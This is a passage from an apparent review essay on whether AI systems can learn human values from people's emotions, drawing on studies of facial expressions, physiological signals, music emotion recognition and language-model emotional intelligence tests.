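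A realistic account of someone's mistakes, by contrast, is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The argument about simplicity has a technical weakness, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the right answer had the shortest program, but only if they already knew the right answer.

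People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some beliefs, not learned from observation alone, about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*. Engineers would have to build similar assumptions into a machine.

Recording feelings doesn't avoid the problem. Tears, smiles and a racing pulse are also things people do, so they fit opposite values just as well as choices do. To use them, a machine needs an assumption such as "people usually feel bad when something they value is going badly". Such an assumption is plausible, and appraisal theory and Tappolet's view both support it. Supplying it may be the most useful thing research on emotion can do for value learning.

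### The same tears for opposite reasons

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob's confident play suggests that his may be better. She calls his bet. She may be relying on the odds because she wants to win money, or relying on Bob's confidence because she wants to flatter him by losing. These goals are opposites, but either would lead her to call.

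Tears can be just as ambiguous. Suppose a program predicts a 90% chance that the widow will cry at a slow ballad, and she does. She may have wanted to cry among friends or to stay composed. Before seeing any evidence, we think the two are equally likely. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the odds change.

| Evidence | Probability if she wants to cry | Probability if she wants to stay composed | Odds that she wants to cry |
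|---|---|---|---|
| She cries at the ballad | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 |
| She had asked for it, knowing it makes her cry | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 to 1 |
| A month later, she says she is glad she cried | 0.8 | 0.2 | 28 to 1 |

Her tears don't change the probability that she wanted to cry, and a program that predicted them with certainty would be no better at judging whether she wanted to. Her request and her later comment raise that probability to about 97%.

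These numbers depend on the assumption that people tend to ask for what they want and to be glad when they get it. Suppose an observer thought the widow was equally likely to do the reverse. If she wanted to cry, the probability of her request and her comment together would be the average of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which is 0.29. If she wanted to stay composed, it would be the average of the same two numbers. The odds would go back to 1 to 1, and more evidence of the same kind would not change them.

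With the ordinary assumption, the undertaker could get better evidence than the widow's request, since she may have asked for the ballad only because her husband loved it. He could let her choose between two songs that her husband loved equally, only one of which makes her cry, or notice whether she goes outside when she starts to cry. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about Alice, whose goal would be obvious if we watched her play when she knew Bob's cards.

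### Learning tasks from people's reactions

Engineers who train machines on people's reactions have had to make assumptions of this kind. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) assumed that people smile at drawings they like. They first checked this with seven people and 30 computer-generated sketches. Sketches got higher ratings when people's faces showed more contentment (r = 0.58) or amusement (r = 0.55), and lower ratings when they showed more concentration (r = −0.58) or sadness (r = −0.41).

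They then recorded 28 people's faces through webcams as they looked at 334 sketches. One network learned to predict expressions from the code that the drawing program used for each sketch. A second network learned to adjust the code to make the predicted expressions more positive. In a blind comparison, people preferred the new sketches to the old ones 62% of the time (2,843 choices to 1,770). This improvement came from only 63 to 69 examples for each kind of object.

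But people also smiled for other reasons, such as the idea of an AI drawing pictures or the sight of their own faces on the screen, and one person beamed at a scribble. People also looked sadder as they saw more sketches. The program seems to have learned to draw cats with larger, smiling faces. In this case that was harmless because people liked the cats, which the researchers could find out by asking them.

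In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) used a physical sign of fear to train a self-driving car. Four people each drove a simulated car around a maze for about 20 minutes while a sensor on one finger measured their pulse. When people are frightened, less blood reaches their fingers and the pulse wave shrinks, often before a crash. McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict the size of the pulse wave from the driver's view. They then trained the self-driving car with the reward λr + (1 − λ)r̃, where r is the task reward, such as speed, r̃ is the predicted size of the pulse wave (larger means calmer), and λ sets the balance.

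The car learned fastest with a mixture, such as λ = 0.25. With lower values of λ, which give predicted calm even more weight, it avoided crashes but barely moved. For example, suppose a stationary car scores 0 for speed and 1 for calm, and a moving one scores 1 for speed and 0.7 for calm. With λ = 0, the stationary car scores higher overall, 1 to 0.7. With λ = 0.25, the moving car does, 0.775 to 0.75. The drivers' fear was good evidence of danger, and worked better than a simple measure of distance from the walls, but they weren't driving in order to avoid fear.

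In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tied participants' pay to a simulated taxi's score so that the researchers would know what the participants wanted. Seventeen people watched the taxi earn 6 points for picking up a passenger and lose 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. They were not asked to teach it anything. A neural network learned to estimate the points from their faces and head movements alone.

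Six of the researchers had tried a similar task, ranking the three events by watching people's reactions, and only one did clearly better than chance. The network also beat chance, and Cui and colleagues then tested it live with ten new people. The taxi updated its estimates of the points from their reactions, and in nine of the ten sessions it did better than a taxi that moved at random. In seven, it ended up favouring a set of points that would lead it to drive well.

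The network also worked for a different task, in which a robot sorted cans for recycling. It used viewers' faces to rank eight of the robot's performances, and its ranking agreed fairly well with the true one (τ = 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). So people's reactions can reveal whether things are going well for them. But the payments made everyone want the taxi to earn points, so the experiment didn't test whether a network could tell the widow who wants to cry from the one who doesn't.

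### Brain signals and simulated users

More recent projects have looked for signals other than facial expressions. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used a brain signal that appears when someone notices a mistake. They trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. The arm's reward fell as the estimated probability that someone had noticed a mistake rose. The arm also got rewards for succeeding and penalties for collisions.

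Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time with the signals. It never succeeded with the rewards and penalties alone, and it succeeded 54% of the time when engineers also rewarded it for staying close to an ideal path. The signals were useful even though the program often misread them. But they came from old recordings of 12 people watching a different robot, so the experiment can't show that the arm learned how a person would like it to move.

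In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) measured blood flow in the front of the brain while 25 people watched or controlled a robot or a character in a simple video game. They used programs to estimate from the blood flow how well the robot or character was performing. On a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, the programs scored 67% when there were two levels of performance to choose from and 46% when there were three. The programs needed some data from each new person to work well, and the team has not yet used the signals to train anything.

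Other researchers have replaced the person with a simulation. In *RLVER* (2025), a language model talks to a simulated user whose emotion score, from 0 to 100, changes after every reply. The final score is the model's reward. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) scores a simulated user's next emotion only as +1, 0 or −1, and the model learns to prefer replies that score higher than the alternatives. *EIBench* (2026) rewards each reply that makes a simulated user less upset or more willing to engage.

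These methods need no cameras or sensors, but they rely on a stronger assumption. The earlier experiments used feelings as clues to how well a taxi or a robot was doing, whereas these methods make improving the simulated user's emotional state the task itself. If someone says he feels guilty for missing his mother's funeral, a reply that excuses him may receive a higher reward than one that helps him make it up to his sister.

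### Combining feelings with judgement

The natural reply to all these objections is that a machine could consider what people say they want and what they believe after thinking it over, as well as their feelings. The widow's pain would count as evidence about the song, but her belief that promises to the dead are binding would count for more.

People could decide for themselves how much their feelings should count. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that people could authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher goals. For example, a man who wants to stop drinking could tell a system to give little weight to how much he enjoys a drink. The system would still need to predict his enjoyment to help it work out when he is likely to give in.

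Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies here, since trusting people's considered judgements is itself a normative assumption. It seems a better assumption than trusting their pleasure, because people can take their feelings into account when making these judgements. But the judgements can be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the same questions come in a different order.

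Machines can already learn from people's judgements without using feelings. For *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) collected people's ratings of described actions on ten values, including fairness and honesty. In their basic set-up, a program repeatedly chose one of ten actions, drawn from a list of 50, and received a reward close to the human rating. Programs learned faster, and chose fewer bad actions while learning, when they judged the similarity of actions more as people do. For example, a program that treats stealing sweets as similar to stealing money can learn that both are bad from a low reward for either one.

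Researchers could extend this experiment to find out whether feelings add anything. They would record how people felt about a set of real decisions, what those people said they wanted at the time, and what they thought a month later, once they knew the results. They would then train one program on the feelings, another on the statements and a third on both, and have each predict the later judgements for decisions it had not seen.

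The most informative decisions would be those where people's feelings and statements conflict, as the widow's do, because a program could predict the others correctly from either source. The researchers would also need to ask people for their considered judgements twice, because no program can be expected to predict those judgements more reliably than people repeat them. If the third program did better than the second on the conflicting cases, feelings would contain information about people's values that their statements had left out. If it did no better, engineers could rely on what people say and leave out the sensors.

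## How well machines predict the emotions in music

Whether machines can learn human values from feelings depends partly on how well they can predict those feelings. Music is a good test case because researchers have worked on it since 1988, when a program matched moods to chords and produced descriptions such as "hopeful mood". Eerola and Anderson (2026) trace the field to that program and pool its recent results in *A Meta-Analysis of Music Emotion Recognition Studies*. Most studies try to predict the emotion people hear in the music rather than the one they feel.

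### How engineers build a music-emotion model

Engineers first need music and people to rate it. For *Memo2496*, Li, Chen and Zhang (2025) collected 2,496 instrumental tracks, mostly from free-music websites. They chose instrumentals because lyrics carry their own meaning, and they set every track to the same average loudness.

Thirty musically trained raters then moved a point around a disc on a screen to show the music's valence and arousal at each moment as it played. The team told them to judge the emotion the music conveyed, not their own reaction. To check raters' consistency, the team hid a repeated track among 20 practice tracks. Raters passed if their two tracings of that track were on average no more than 0.25 apart, on a disc 2 units across.

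Li and colleagues then averaged each tracing over the same minute of music, and averaged the results across the raters, about twenty per track, to get two numbers for each track. A hymn that begins gloomily and ends triumphantly gets a score somewhere in between, and so does a tune that half the raters find cheerful and half find sad.

The engineers also have to turn the sound into numbers. The older method is to measure features that people have chosen, such as tempo, loudness and major or minor key. Li and colleagues instead used pictures of the sound that show the energy in each frequency band over time, and let a neural network find useful patterns in them. Many engineers now start with a network already trained on a large collection of recordings to represent sound, and train only a small extra part on the emotion ratings.

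Predicting a rating from these numbers is called *regression*. A simple program might predict arousal, on a scale from 1 to 9, as 0.5 + 0.04 × beats per minute. A hymn at 60 beats per minute gets 2.9 and a dance hit at 125 gets 5.5. If listeners rated them 2 and 7, the program is 0.9 too high on the hymn and 1.5 too low on the hit. Training adjusts the 0.5 and the 0.04 to minimize the sum of the squared errors over all the training songs. A neural network can be trained the same way, but it has many more adjustable numbers.

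Finally, the engineers test the program on songs it did not train on. Often they divide a dataset into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat this until every part has been used for testing. This shows whether the program has only memorised its training songs. But the test songs still come from the same collection, with ratings from the same kind of people following the same instructions.

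### What 290 models achieved

Eerola and Anderson started with 553 records published between 2014 and 2024. They dropped most as irrelevant and others for poor reporting or doubtful journals, leaving 34 studies with 290 models. Twenty-two studies predicted valence and arousal as numbers, using 102 models for each. The other 12 sorted music into two to eight categories, such as happy or calm. The best of those averaged 0.87 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

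The table gives the correlations for valence and arousal, and the share of variation each explains, which is the correlation squared. It also includes the figures Eerola and Anderson quote from a 2013 review.

| | Valence, r | Variation explained | Arousal, r | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in each study | 0.67 | 45% | 0.81 | 65% |
| All models | 0.58 | 34% | 0.79 | 63% |
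| 2013 review | 0.51 | 26% | 0.83 | 69% |

Counting only the best model in each study overstates how well models predict emotion, because someone who wants to use a model has to choose it before seeing the results. Eerola and Anderson reply that many of the other models are simple baselines included only for comparison. A fair figure for valence probably lies between the figure for the best models and the figure for all models. The best correlations for valence also vary widely between studies, from 0.13 to 0.92, which means the models explain between 2% and 85% of the variation.

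The simplest methods did best. Linear models, which add up weighted features as in the example above, averaged 0.78 for valence, compared with 0.47 for neural networks. The difference may be due more to the data than to the methods. Linear models are common in psychology, where researchers tend to use small sets of music and collect ratings carefully. Neural networks need far more examples than this field usually has. The typical study that predicted valence and arousal used about 320 pieces of music, while image researchers often have more than 100,000 labelled pictures.

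Valence prediction has improved since 2013, but arousal prediction has not. One possible reason is that arousal models are already close to the limit set by the ratings. At the reliability of 0.76 that Strauss and colleagues found with twenty raters, a model that captured everything the raters shared would reach a correlation of √0.76 = 0.87 with the average rating, not far above the arousal models' 0.81. This comparison is rough because the reliability figure covers many kinds of felt emotion. Eerola and Anderson also suspect that measurement error limits progress, but they say nobody can yet tell how much comes from the ratings, the features or the models.

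### What happens with new songs

The correlations in the meta-analysis mostly come from models tested on songs from the same collections they were trained on. In *Predicting Music Valence and Arousal via Textual and Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Dai, Tan and Yang (2026) tested models on a different collection, MER60, which has 60 clips of Western pop, each rated by 40 people in a laboratory. The models had trained on either DEAM, a large collection rated by online workers, or CH818, which has 818 clips of Chinese pop rated by three experts. The scores are R², so 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

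| Model | Training songs | Valence, home songs | Valence, MER60 | Arousal, MER60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music2Emo | DEAM and two other sets | 0.518 | −0.438 | 0.511 |
| Dai and colleagues' audio model | DEAM | 0.542 | −0.127 | 0.660 |
| The same audio model | CH818 | 0.430 | 0.110 | 0.783 |
| A much smaller model from 2017 | CH818 | 0.250 | 0.270 | 0.800 |

Music2Emo, a recent model with about 100 million parameters, explained half of the variation in valence on DEAM. On MER60, its squared errors were 44% larger than those from guessing the average rating for every song. The 2017 model seemed weak on its original dataset, but it performed just as well on the new songs.

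Music2Emo might still rank the new songs well, as Program B did in the earlier example. A constant error of 0.978 standard deviations of the ratings would be enough to lower its R² from 0.518 to 0.518 − 0.978² = −0.438 without changing the ranking. But it might also rank them badly, and we can't tell which because Dai and colleagues report only R².

Oddly, a model trained on Chinese pop (CH818) predicted the emotions in Western pop (MER60) better than one trained on DEAM. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the more careful ratings in CH818. Another possible reason is that the raters for CH818 and MER60 used the scales in similar ways, since Yang helped create both datasets.

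The team then tried large language models. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 lyrics transcribed by one program and a description of the music written by another, but no sound. Without any examples, GPT-5 scored 0.699 for arousal and −0.801 for valence. The songs were all at least 15 years old, so GPT-5's training data very likely included writing about them, but its valence scores were still poor.

GPT-5 did much better when given examples. The team gave it rated songs from CH818, along with what their own audio model had predicted for each, and asked it to correct that model's predictions for MER60. It scored 0.805 for arousal and 0.188 for valence with five examples, and 0.874 and 0.427 with 80.

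The last two scores come from GPT-5 and the audio model combined. The audio model by itself scored 0.783 and 0.110, so adding GPT-5 improved the results considerably. But when the team withheld the audio model's predictions, GPT-5 scored only 0.104 for valence, even with 80 examples. The descriptions of the music also contributed to GPT-5's scores. The team had instructed the program that wrote them to reflect "the listener's feelings", so GPT-5 was partly converting another model's description of the mood into a number.

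With only 60 songs, the score of 0.427 could easily be off by 0.1 because of the choice of songs. Still, larger language models did better than smaller ones at this task (GPT-5-mini scored 0.317), so newer models may well do even better.

The arousal score may also help explain why the field's average has not risen. An R² of 0.874 implies a correlation of at least √0.874 = 0.93, above the rough limit of 0.87 suggested earlier. Models can apparently predict arousal very well when 40 people have rated each song under controlled conditions, so noise in the ratings probably accounts for some of the lower scores elsewhere.

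### Why valence is harder

A song's arousal is fairly easy to predict from its sound, because fast and loud music tends to be exciting. Valence has less consistent cues, and people disagree about it more.

The best evidence on disagreement comes from *Cultural invariance in music-evoked emotions* (Yurdum, Simson and colleagues, 2026). In this online experiment, 124,394 people in 189 countries listened to short excerpts and rated how much each one made them *feel* joyful, tearful, dreamy and so on. The music included 276 American chart hits and 118 songs from mostly small-scale societies. The team reduced the ratings to valence and arousal, then estimated how much of the variation came from the song, the listener and the listener's country.

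For the chart hits, differences between listeners accounted for about three times as much of the variation in valence as differences between songs did, but for arousal, songs accounted for nearly eight times as much as listeners. A program that receives only the song has no information about how listeners differ. Averaging over many people removes most of these differences, but with ten or twenty raters per song, enough remains to make average valence noisier than average arousal.

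Some of the disagreement comes from experience outside the music. *Are We There Yet?* lists familiarity with a song, favourite genres, age and musical training among the things that affect ratings. It also describes a study of music videos in which the music explained most of the variation in arousal, while valence depended on both the music and the video. A widow who hears the song from her wedding may respond to images she remembers, which aren't in the audio file.

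Culture seems to matter less than one might expect. Yurdum and colleagues averaged the ratings in each country and compared countries two at a time. The typical correlation for arousal was 0.93 for the chart hits and 0.94 for the unfamiliar songs. For valence, it was 0.70 for the chart hits and 0.93 for the unfamiliar songs. They suggest that cultural differences may shrink when none of the listeners know the musical tradition.

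Listeners who know a musical tradition may listen for different things than those who don't. *Cultural differences in the use of acoustic cues for musical emotion experience* compared people who had grown up with North Indian ragas with people who had not. Tonality, which concerns the notes a raga uses, predicted the first group's average ratings better than rhythm did for all eight emotions. For the other group, rhythm was the better predictor of most emotions. The study used only twelve ragas, so it is weak evidence about how large the difference is, but it shows how a model trained on one group could mislead people about the other. Yurdum and colleagues' experiment might understate the effect of culture, since everyone took part in English and the unfamiliar songs did not include mourning songs.

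Valence is also hard to judge when it is mild. Li and colleagues trained a model to classify each track as positive or negative in valence and high or low in arousal. For tracks with the weakest emotion, it was wrong about 30% of the time on valence and 29% on arousal. For tracks of middling strength, its error rate fell to 15% on arousal but only to 25% on valence. It did worst on music that was both negative and high in arousal, misjudging the valence 40% of the time. Tense, angry music can be as fast and loud as joyful music, so the cues that reveal arousal don't help to tell them apart.

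However, valence can be easier to predict than arousal. In *Emotion and expertise*, a model based on a few musical cues, including major or minor mode, explained 76% of the variation in untrained listeners' valence ratings but only 51% in their arousal ratings. Mode is a strong clue to valence in music that uses major and minor conventionally. *Learning to Predict Performance-induced Emotion Differences in Classical Piano Music* (2026) reports that many models rely on such broad clues, along with overall tempo and loudness. These models can miss differences between pianists, so they may predict nearly the same valence for a tender and a brisk performance of the same prelude.

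### From the emotion in the song to the emotion in the listener

A funeral director needs to know what mourners will feel, and felt emotion does not seem to be much harder to predict than perceived emotion when researchers average it over many listeners. *Are We There Yet?* classes the ratings in PMEmo, a collection of 794 pop songs, as felt emotion. Music2Emo scored an R² of 0.547 for valence and 0.794 for arousal on PMEmo, against 0.518 and 0.623 on DEAM, which has ratings of perceived emotion. The collections differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that felt emotion is easier to predict. The strong agreement between countries in Yurdum and colleagues' experiment also suggests that average felt responses have a large shared part that a model could learn.

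The average can still be wrong for a particular occasion. People often feel an emotion less strongly than they hear it in the music. Schubert suggests that this is because listeners tend to catch the emotion, but something else, such as the social setting, can hold the feeling back. If so, a cousin trying to stay composed in a crowded church may feel less than he would if he heard the same song alone in his car, and analyzing the song won't reveal the difference.

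Bodily signals might fill part of this gap, but *Predicting musically induced emotions from physiological inputs* describes an earlier experiment in which adding heart rate and skin conductance to acoustic features only slightly improved a model's predictions of felt emotion.

Chills are a harder test because they are so personal. *Suppressing the Chills* describes them as a feeling of emotion with gooseflesh, shivers or tingling, and says researchers link them to moments of peak pleasure. In *The Relationship Between Valence and Chills in Music*, de Fleurian and Pearce (2021) used Spotify's automatic measurements to compare 988 tracks that people had reported as giving them chills, each with a track of similar length and popularity by the same artist. The chills tracks were sadder, slower and less intense on average.

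A program that recommended songs by the valence it measured in the sound would therefore tend to rank these tracks, which gave some listeners great pleasure, below others by the same artist. Many people enjoy sad music, so the sadness is not a measurement error. The study compares tracks, not people, so we can't learn from it who will get chills from a given song, or when.

### Predicting one listener

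*Personalized Dynamic Music Emotion Recognition with Dual-Scale Attention-Based Meta-Learning* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built to predict how individuals would rate the emotion in a song every half second. During training, the model repeatedly adjusted to a rater using a single song, then predicted that rater's responses to other songs. It could then do the same for a new person.

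The model's predictions had a correlation with average ratings of 0.675 for arousal and 0.221 for valence. With individual ratings, the correlations were 0.541 and 0.154, so the predictions accounted for only about 2% of the variation in individual valence ratings. These figures are not comparable with those in the meta-analysis, because ratings made every half second are much harder to predict than one overall score per song. The drop from average to individual ratings is what one would expect if each person's response is partly their own.

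Learning from one song helped the model, but only in a limited way. When Zhang and colleagues tested it without the training that adapts it to individuals, its typical error for arousal rose from 0.236 to 0.309, but the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.566. So the model seems to learn from one song how a person uses the scale, for example that she rates everything as rather calm, but very little about which moments strike her differently from other people. Yurdum and colleagues' figures for listeners have a similar limitation. They measure whether someone tends to give high or low ratings in general, not whether a particular song affects her unusually.

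In a further test, 22 people adjusted the model's curve for one song and then ranked several curves for ten others. For arousal, they ranked the personalised curve above the average of the original raters. This is encouraging because it means a model with a little information about a listener can describe what she hears better than other people's average rating does.

A newer approach gives the model much more information about the listener. *MusicTwins* (Liessens Dujardin and Miao, 2026) used writing by 85 Reddit users to train an audio model to answer questions about music as a particular person would. The model gets a summary of the person's background, opinions and tastes, and can look up their writing. The questions cover what people notice in the music, what it reminds them of, whether they like it, how it makes them feel and how they use it.

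The researchers tested the model on 600 questions about ten people who were not in the training data. Another AI model compared most of the answers with what the person had written. Training raised the overall score from 45.5 to 56.7 out of 100. On questions where the person had written nothing directly relevant, the score rose from 31.5 to 40.7. Those questions are the closest to predicting how the widow will respond to a song she has never mentioned, and the model's answers were still far from a good match. The music was mostly classical, and people who write about it at length online are probably easier to imitate than most people.

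A person's consistency limits how accurately a model can predict their ratings. Li and colleagues cite research in which people who rated the same music twice changed their ratings by about 8% of the scale, while the average spread of ratings was 12.2% of the scale. Some of what looks like personal taste may therefore be inconsistency, and failing to predict it should not count against a model.

Other differences are stable, and averaging hides them. If half the mourners find a brass band uplifting and half find it unbearable, a model that predicted the average perfectly would predict a neutral response, which is wrong for every mourner. *Known Music, Unknown Response* (2026) makes this point about models that forecast arousal from average ratings. It recommends using them to shortlist music for a human editor rather than to choose automatically what to play. A funeral director could similarly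 play the widow three suggestions and ask her to choose.

### What music can tell a machine about values

A song usually neither helps nor harms the listener, so music is a good test of whether a machine can predict a feeling from a pattern in the world without first working out what the person wants. A machine can clearly do this for average arousal, and often for average valence, at least on music and raters like those it learned from.

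The same feature makes music a poor source of evidence about values. Mazeika and colleagues want to learn values from feelings because feelings reflect how people judge events in relation to their goals. But sudden loudness or a fast beat may excite people almost by reflex, and such excitement reveals little about their goals. Other responses, such as a widow's tears at her wedding song, do depend on what matters to the person, but they also depend heavily on memory and circumstances, which models that work from the sound alone don't have.

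Moral values are even harder to learn this way, because they concern how people should treat each other and can require someone to do what feels worse. The raters in these experiments didn't have to give anything up for anyone else, and the researchers didn't ask them whether anything was right or wrong. The widow's football song sounds the same whether or not she promised to play it, so a model that receives only the sound must give it the same score either way.

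Yurdum and colleagues found that listeners' feelings distinguished lullabies from dance songs more clearly than they distinguished the other kinds of song. A machine could use ratings of these feelings to find a song that would settle a crying baby, but it couldn't learn from them that someone ought to sing it.

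## How well machines predict feelings from faces, bodies and words

A recording of a hymn contains no information about the widow listening to it. A machine that also used her face, her pulse and her own account of the funeral might learn how she feels, not only how people usually feel. Whether it can depends on how closely these signs match her feelings.

### What a face gives away

Many people, and some technology companies, assume that each emotion has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. People make the expected face more often than chance would predict, but in a meta-analysis of 47 studies that the review cites, they made it in only 19% of emotional episodes on average.

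People also make these faces without feeling the emotion. The review describes two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Interacting with the audience predicted a full smile, the kind that wrinkles the corners of the eyes, better than the winner's reported happiness did. In the first study, only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way, and all of them were interacting with someone at the time.

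In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found that an emotion appeared with its full predicted expression 13% of the time on average, or 23% if partial expressions count. The strength of the emotion and of the expression had a correlation of 0.30. They concluded that emotions don't reliably produce the predicted faces. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, because the link is stronger than 76% of the average effects reported in earlier reviews in personality and social psychology.

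Both sides can be right about the numbers, because an expression can be linked to an emotion and still be a poor guide to what one person feels. Suppose people are angry 10% of the time, and scowl in 20% of their angry moments and 4% of their other moments. In 1,000 moments, they will scowl 20 times in anger and 36 times for other reasons, such as concentration. A scowl raises the chance that someone is angry from 10% to 36%, which is a large effect. But a program that treated every scowl as anger would be wrong about 36 of the 56 scowls and would miss 80 of the 100 angry moments.

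Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, filmed 163 Dutch speakers, each alone in a room, talking about times they had felt 22 positive emotions. Nine of the emotions had their own facial pattern, hope and inspiration shared one (raised eyebrows), and five, including admiration, had no particular facial movement. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, people on video calls reported feeling angry, sad or joyful as the researchers intended, but their faces showed no significant difference in anger or sadness. Their faces also showed about as much joy when they were angry as when they were joyful, perhaps because people smile at each other politely on calls.

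### One face and many faces

Faces predict feelings much better when researchers average them across many viewers. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos, along with reports of what they felt. The team used ratings of each face, from people and from a neural network, to predict the average feeling each video produced. Averaging enough viewers' faces would raise the correlation between predicted and reported feelings to an estimated 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. With only one viewer's face, the correlations with the same average were 0.26 and 0.14.

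That doesn't make a single face useless for learning about its owner. About 70% of what faces revealed about reported feelings was specific to the individual, so a viewer's own face contained information about her that other people's faces did not. Cowen and colleagues couldn't say how accurately it revealed her feelings, because they didn't know how consistently people report them. They had also told people to react expressively, which the widow may be trying hard not to do. (Several of the researchers, including Cowen, work for Hume AI, which has a commercial interest in such measurements.)

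The study also shows how badly a model can fail on people unlike those it was trained on. A model trained on American faces predicted Japanese viewers' average feelings with a correlation of 0.01. Japanese viewers made similar expressions, but many were weaker, which made the model's predictions inaccurate. When the team rescaled the expressions in each country to have the same average and spread, the correlation rose to 0.67, though the Japanese data came from only 61 people. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review, describes much the same pattern across studies of spontaneous expressions, with people in different cultures making similar faces but differing in how strongly and how often they make them. Rescaling is simple, but engineers can do it only if they have data from the group and know who belongs to it.

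### What observers see and what people feel

Machines have become good at judging what a face seems to express. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models that process both images and text on 2,500 portraits, which four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. The team asked each model whether a face expressed each emotion and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". On the five emotions the experts agreed about most, the models' agreement with an individual expert averaged 0.553, compared with 0.468 between two experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

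The way engineers ask a model for ratings can greatly change its score. When the same eleven models wrote out their ratings as text, they averaged 0.425, which would have put them below the experts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at chance with a prompt that required exactly 25 emotions for every face, and 0.432 with a prompt that didn't. Some earlier findings that models can't read faces may therefore have resulted from the prompts used.

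However, image generators had made all 2,500 portraits, so there were no real feelings to predict, and the models could only be compared with observers' impressions. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) compares a model with both observers and self-reports, using people who were exchanging objects with a robot. The model's descriptions of their emotions had a similarity of 0.860 to observers' descriptions, but 0.693 to the people's own reports. The two figures come from separate studies, and people reported their feelings only after the exchange, so memory may account for some of the gap.

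The gap is larger for speech. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on podcast clips that listeners had rated for valence and arousal. They tested the models on recordings of people who talked about their lives and rated their own feelings straight afterwards. They measured accuracy by *concordance*, which is like a correlation but also falls when predictions are too high or too low overall. For valence, a text model's predictions had a concordance of 0.64 with listeners' ratings, but 0.31 with the speakers' own. For arousal, a speech model's concordance fell from 0.48 to 0.03.

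Human listeners did no better. Their ratings agreed with the speakers' own at 0.30 for valence and −0.04 for arousal. A better model trained on listeners' ratings would probably match those ratings more closely, but not the speakers' own by much. A widow at a funeral may sound calm to both listeners and software while her heart is pounding.

El-Tawil and colleagues found that the gap nearly closed in one condition, for passages rated highly significant to the speaker. They had a language model rate each passage's personal significance from 1 to 5. The same model predicted the speaker's valence at 0.8 for passages rated 5, but did barely better than chance for those rated 1 or 2. This would help value learning, because people's feelings would be easiest to predict when they were talking about what mattered to them.

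Another possible explanation is that people probably have stronger feelings about significant events, both good and bad, and a wedding is easier to tell from a funeral than one ordinary day from another. The researchers found almost no correlation between significance and valence. But the correlation would also be near zero if very good and very bad events both scored high on significance and neutral ones scored low, so this check doesn't rule out the explanation.

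### Pulse, skin and brain signals

The widow can compose her face more easily than her pulse, but Barrett and colleagues report that heart rate, sweating and similar measures do not reliably distinguish one emotion from another. A racing heart can accompany fear, anger, excitement or exercise. Bodily signals are more useful when the situation has already narrowed the possibilities, as in the driving simulator described earlier, where a weaker pulse in the finger usually meant that the driver expected to crash.

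Differences between people's bodies also make feelings harder to predict. Suppose Ann's pulse rises from 60 to 75 when a film frightens her, and Ben's rises from 80 to 95. A program trained on Ann's data might label any pulse above 68 as fear, and would then label Ben as frightened before the film began. If it first measured each person's resting pulse, it could detect fear in both from the rise of 15.

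So it matters how researchers test such programs. If they shuffle everyone's recordings together and set some aside for testing, the program has already learned what is normal for Ben before it is tested on him. A more realistic test leaves Ben out of training. The brain-signal programs of Santaniello and colleagues needed some data from each new person to work well. Even with data from the right person, the signals may add little, just as heart rate and skin conductance added little in the music experiment mentioned earlier.

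So far, bodily signals look more useful for tracking changes in someone the machine already has data on than for finding out what a stranger feels. A funeral home, for example, usually first meets a widow when her husband dies, so it would have no record of her normal pulse.

### Emotional intelligence tests

Words can describe what happened and why it mattered, which a pulse can't. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six language models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models averaged 81%. People had averaged 56% in the tests' original validation studies, under different conditions.

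*Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, the team's own summary, includes a sample question in which Alex is walking home from work and suddenly feels afraid. The answer marked correct as the most likely cause is footsteps in a dark alley, and the wrong answers include a barking dog behind a fence. The marked answer is sensible for most people, but it could be wrong if a dog had once bitten Alex badly. A high score on such questions means that a model can identify what usually frightens people. One of the tests dates from 2008, so some of its questions may have been in the models' training data.

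ChatGPT-4 could also write such tests. The team gave its versions and the originals to a total of 467 people, and the two were equally difficult. This makes it less likely that the models had only memorised answers, but each new question still has one correct answer for everybody.

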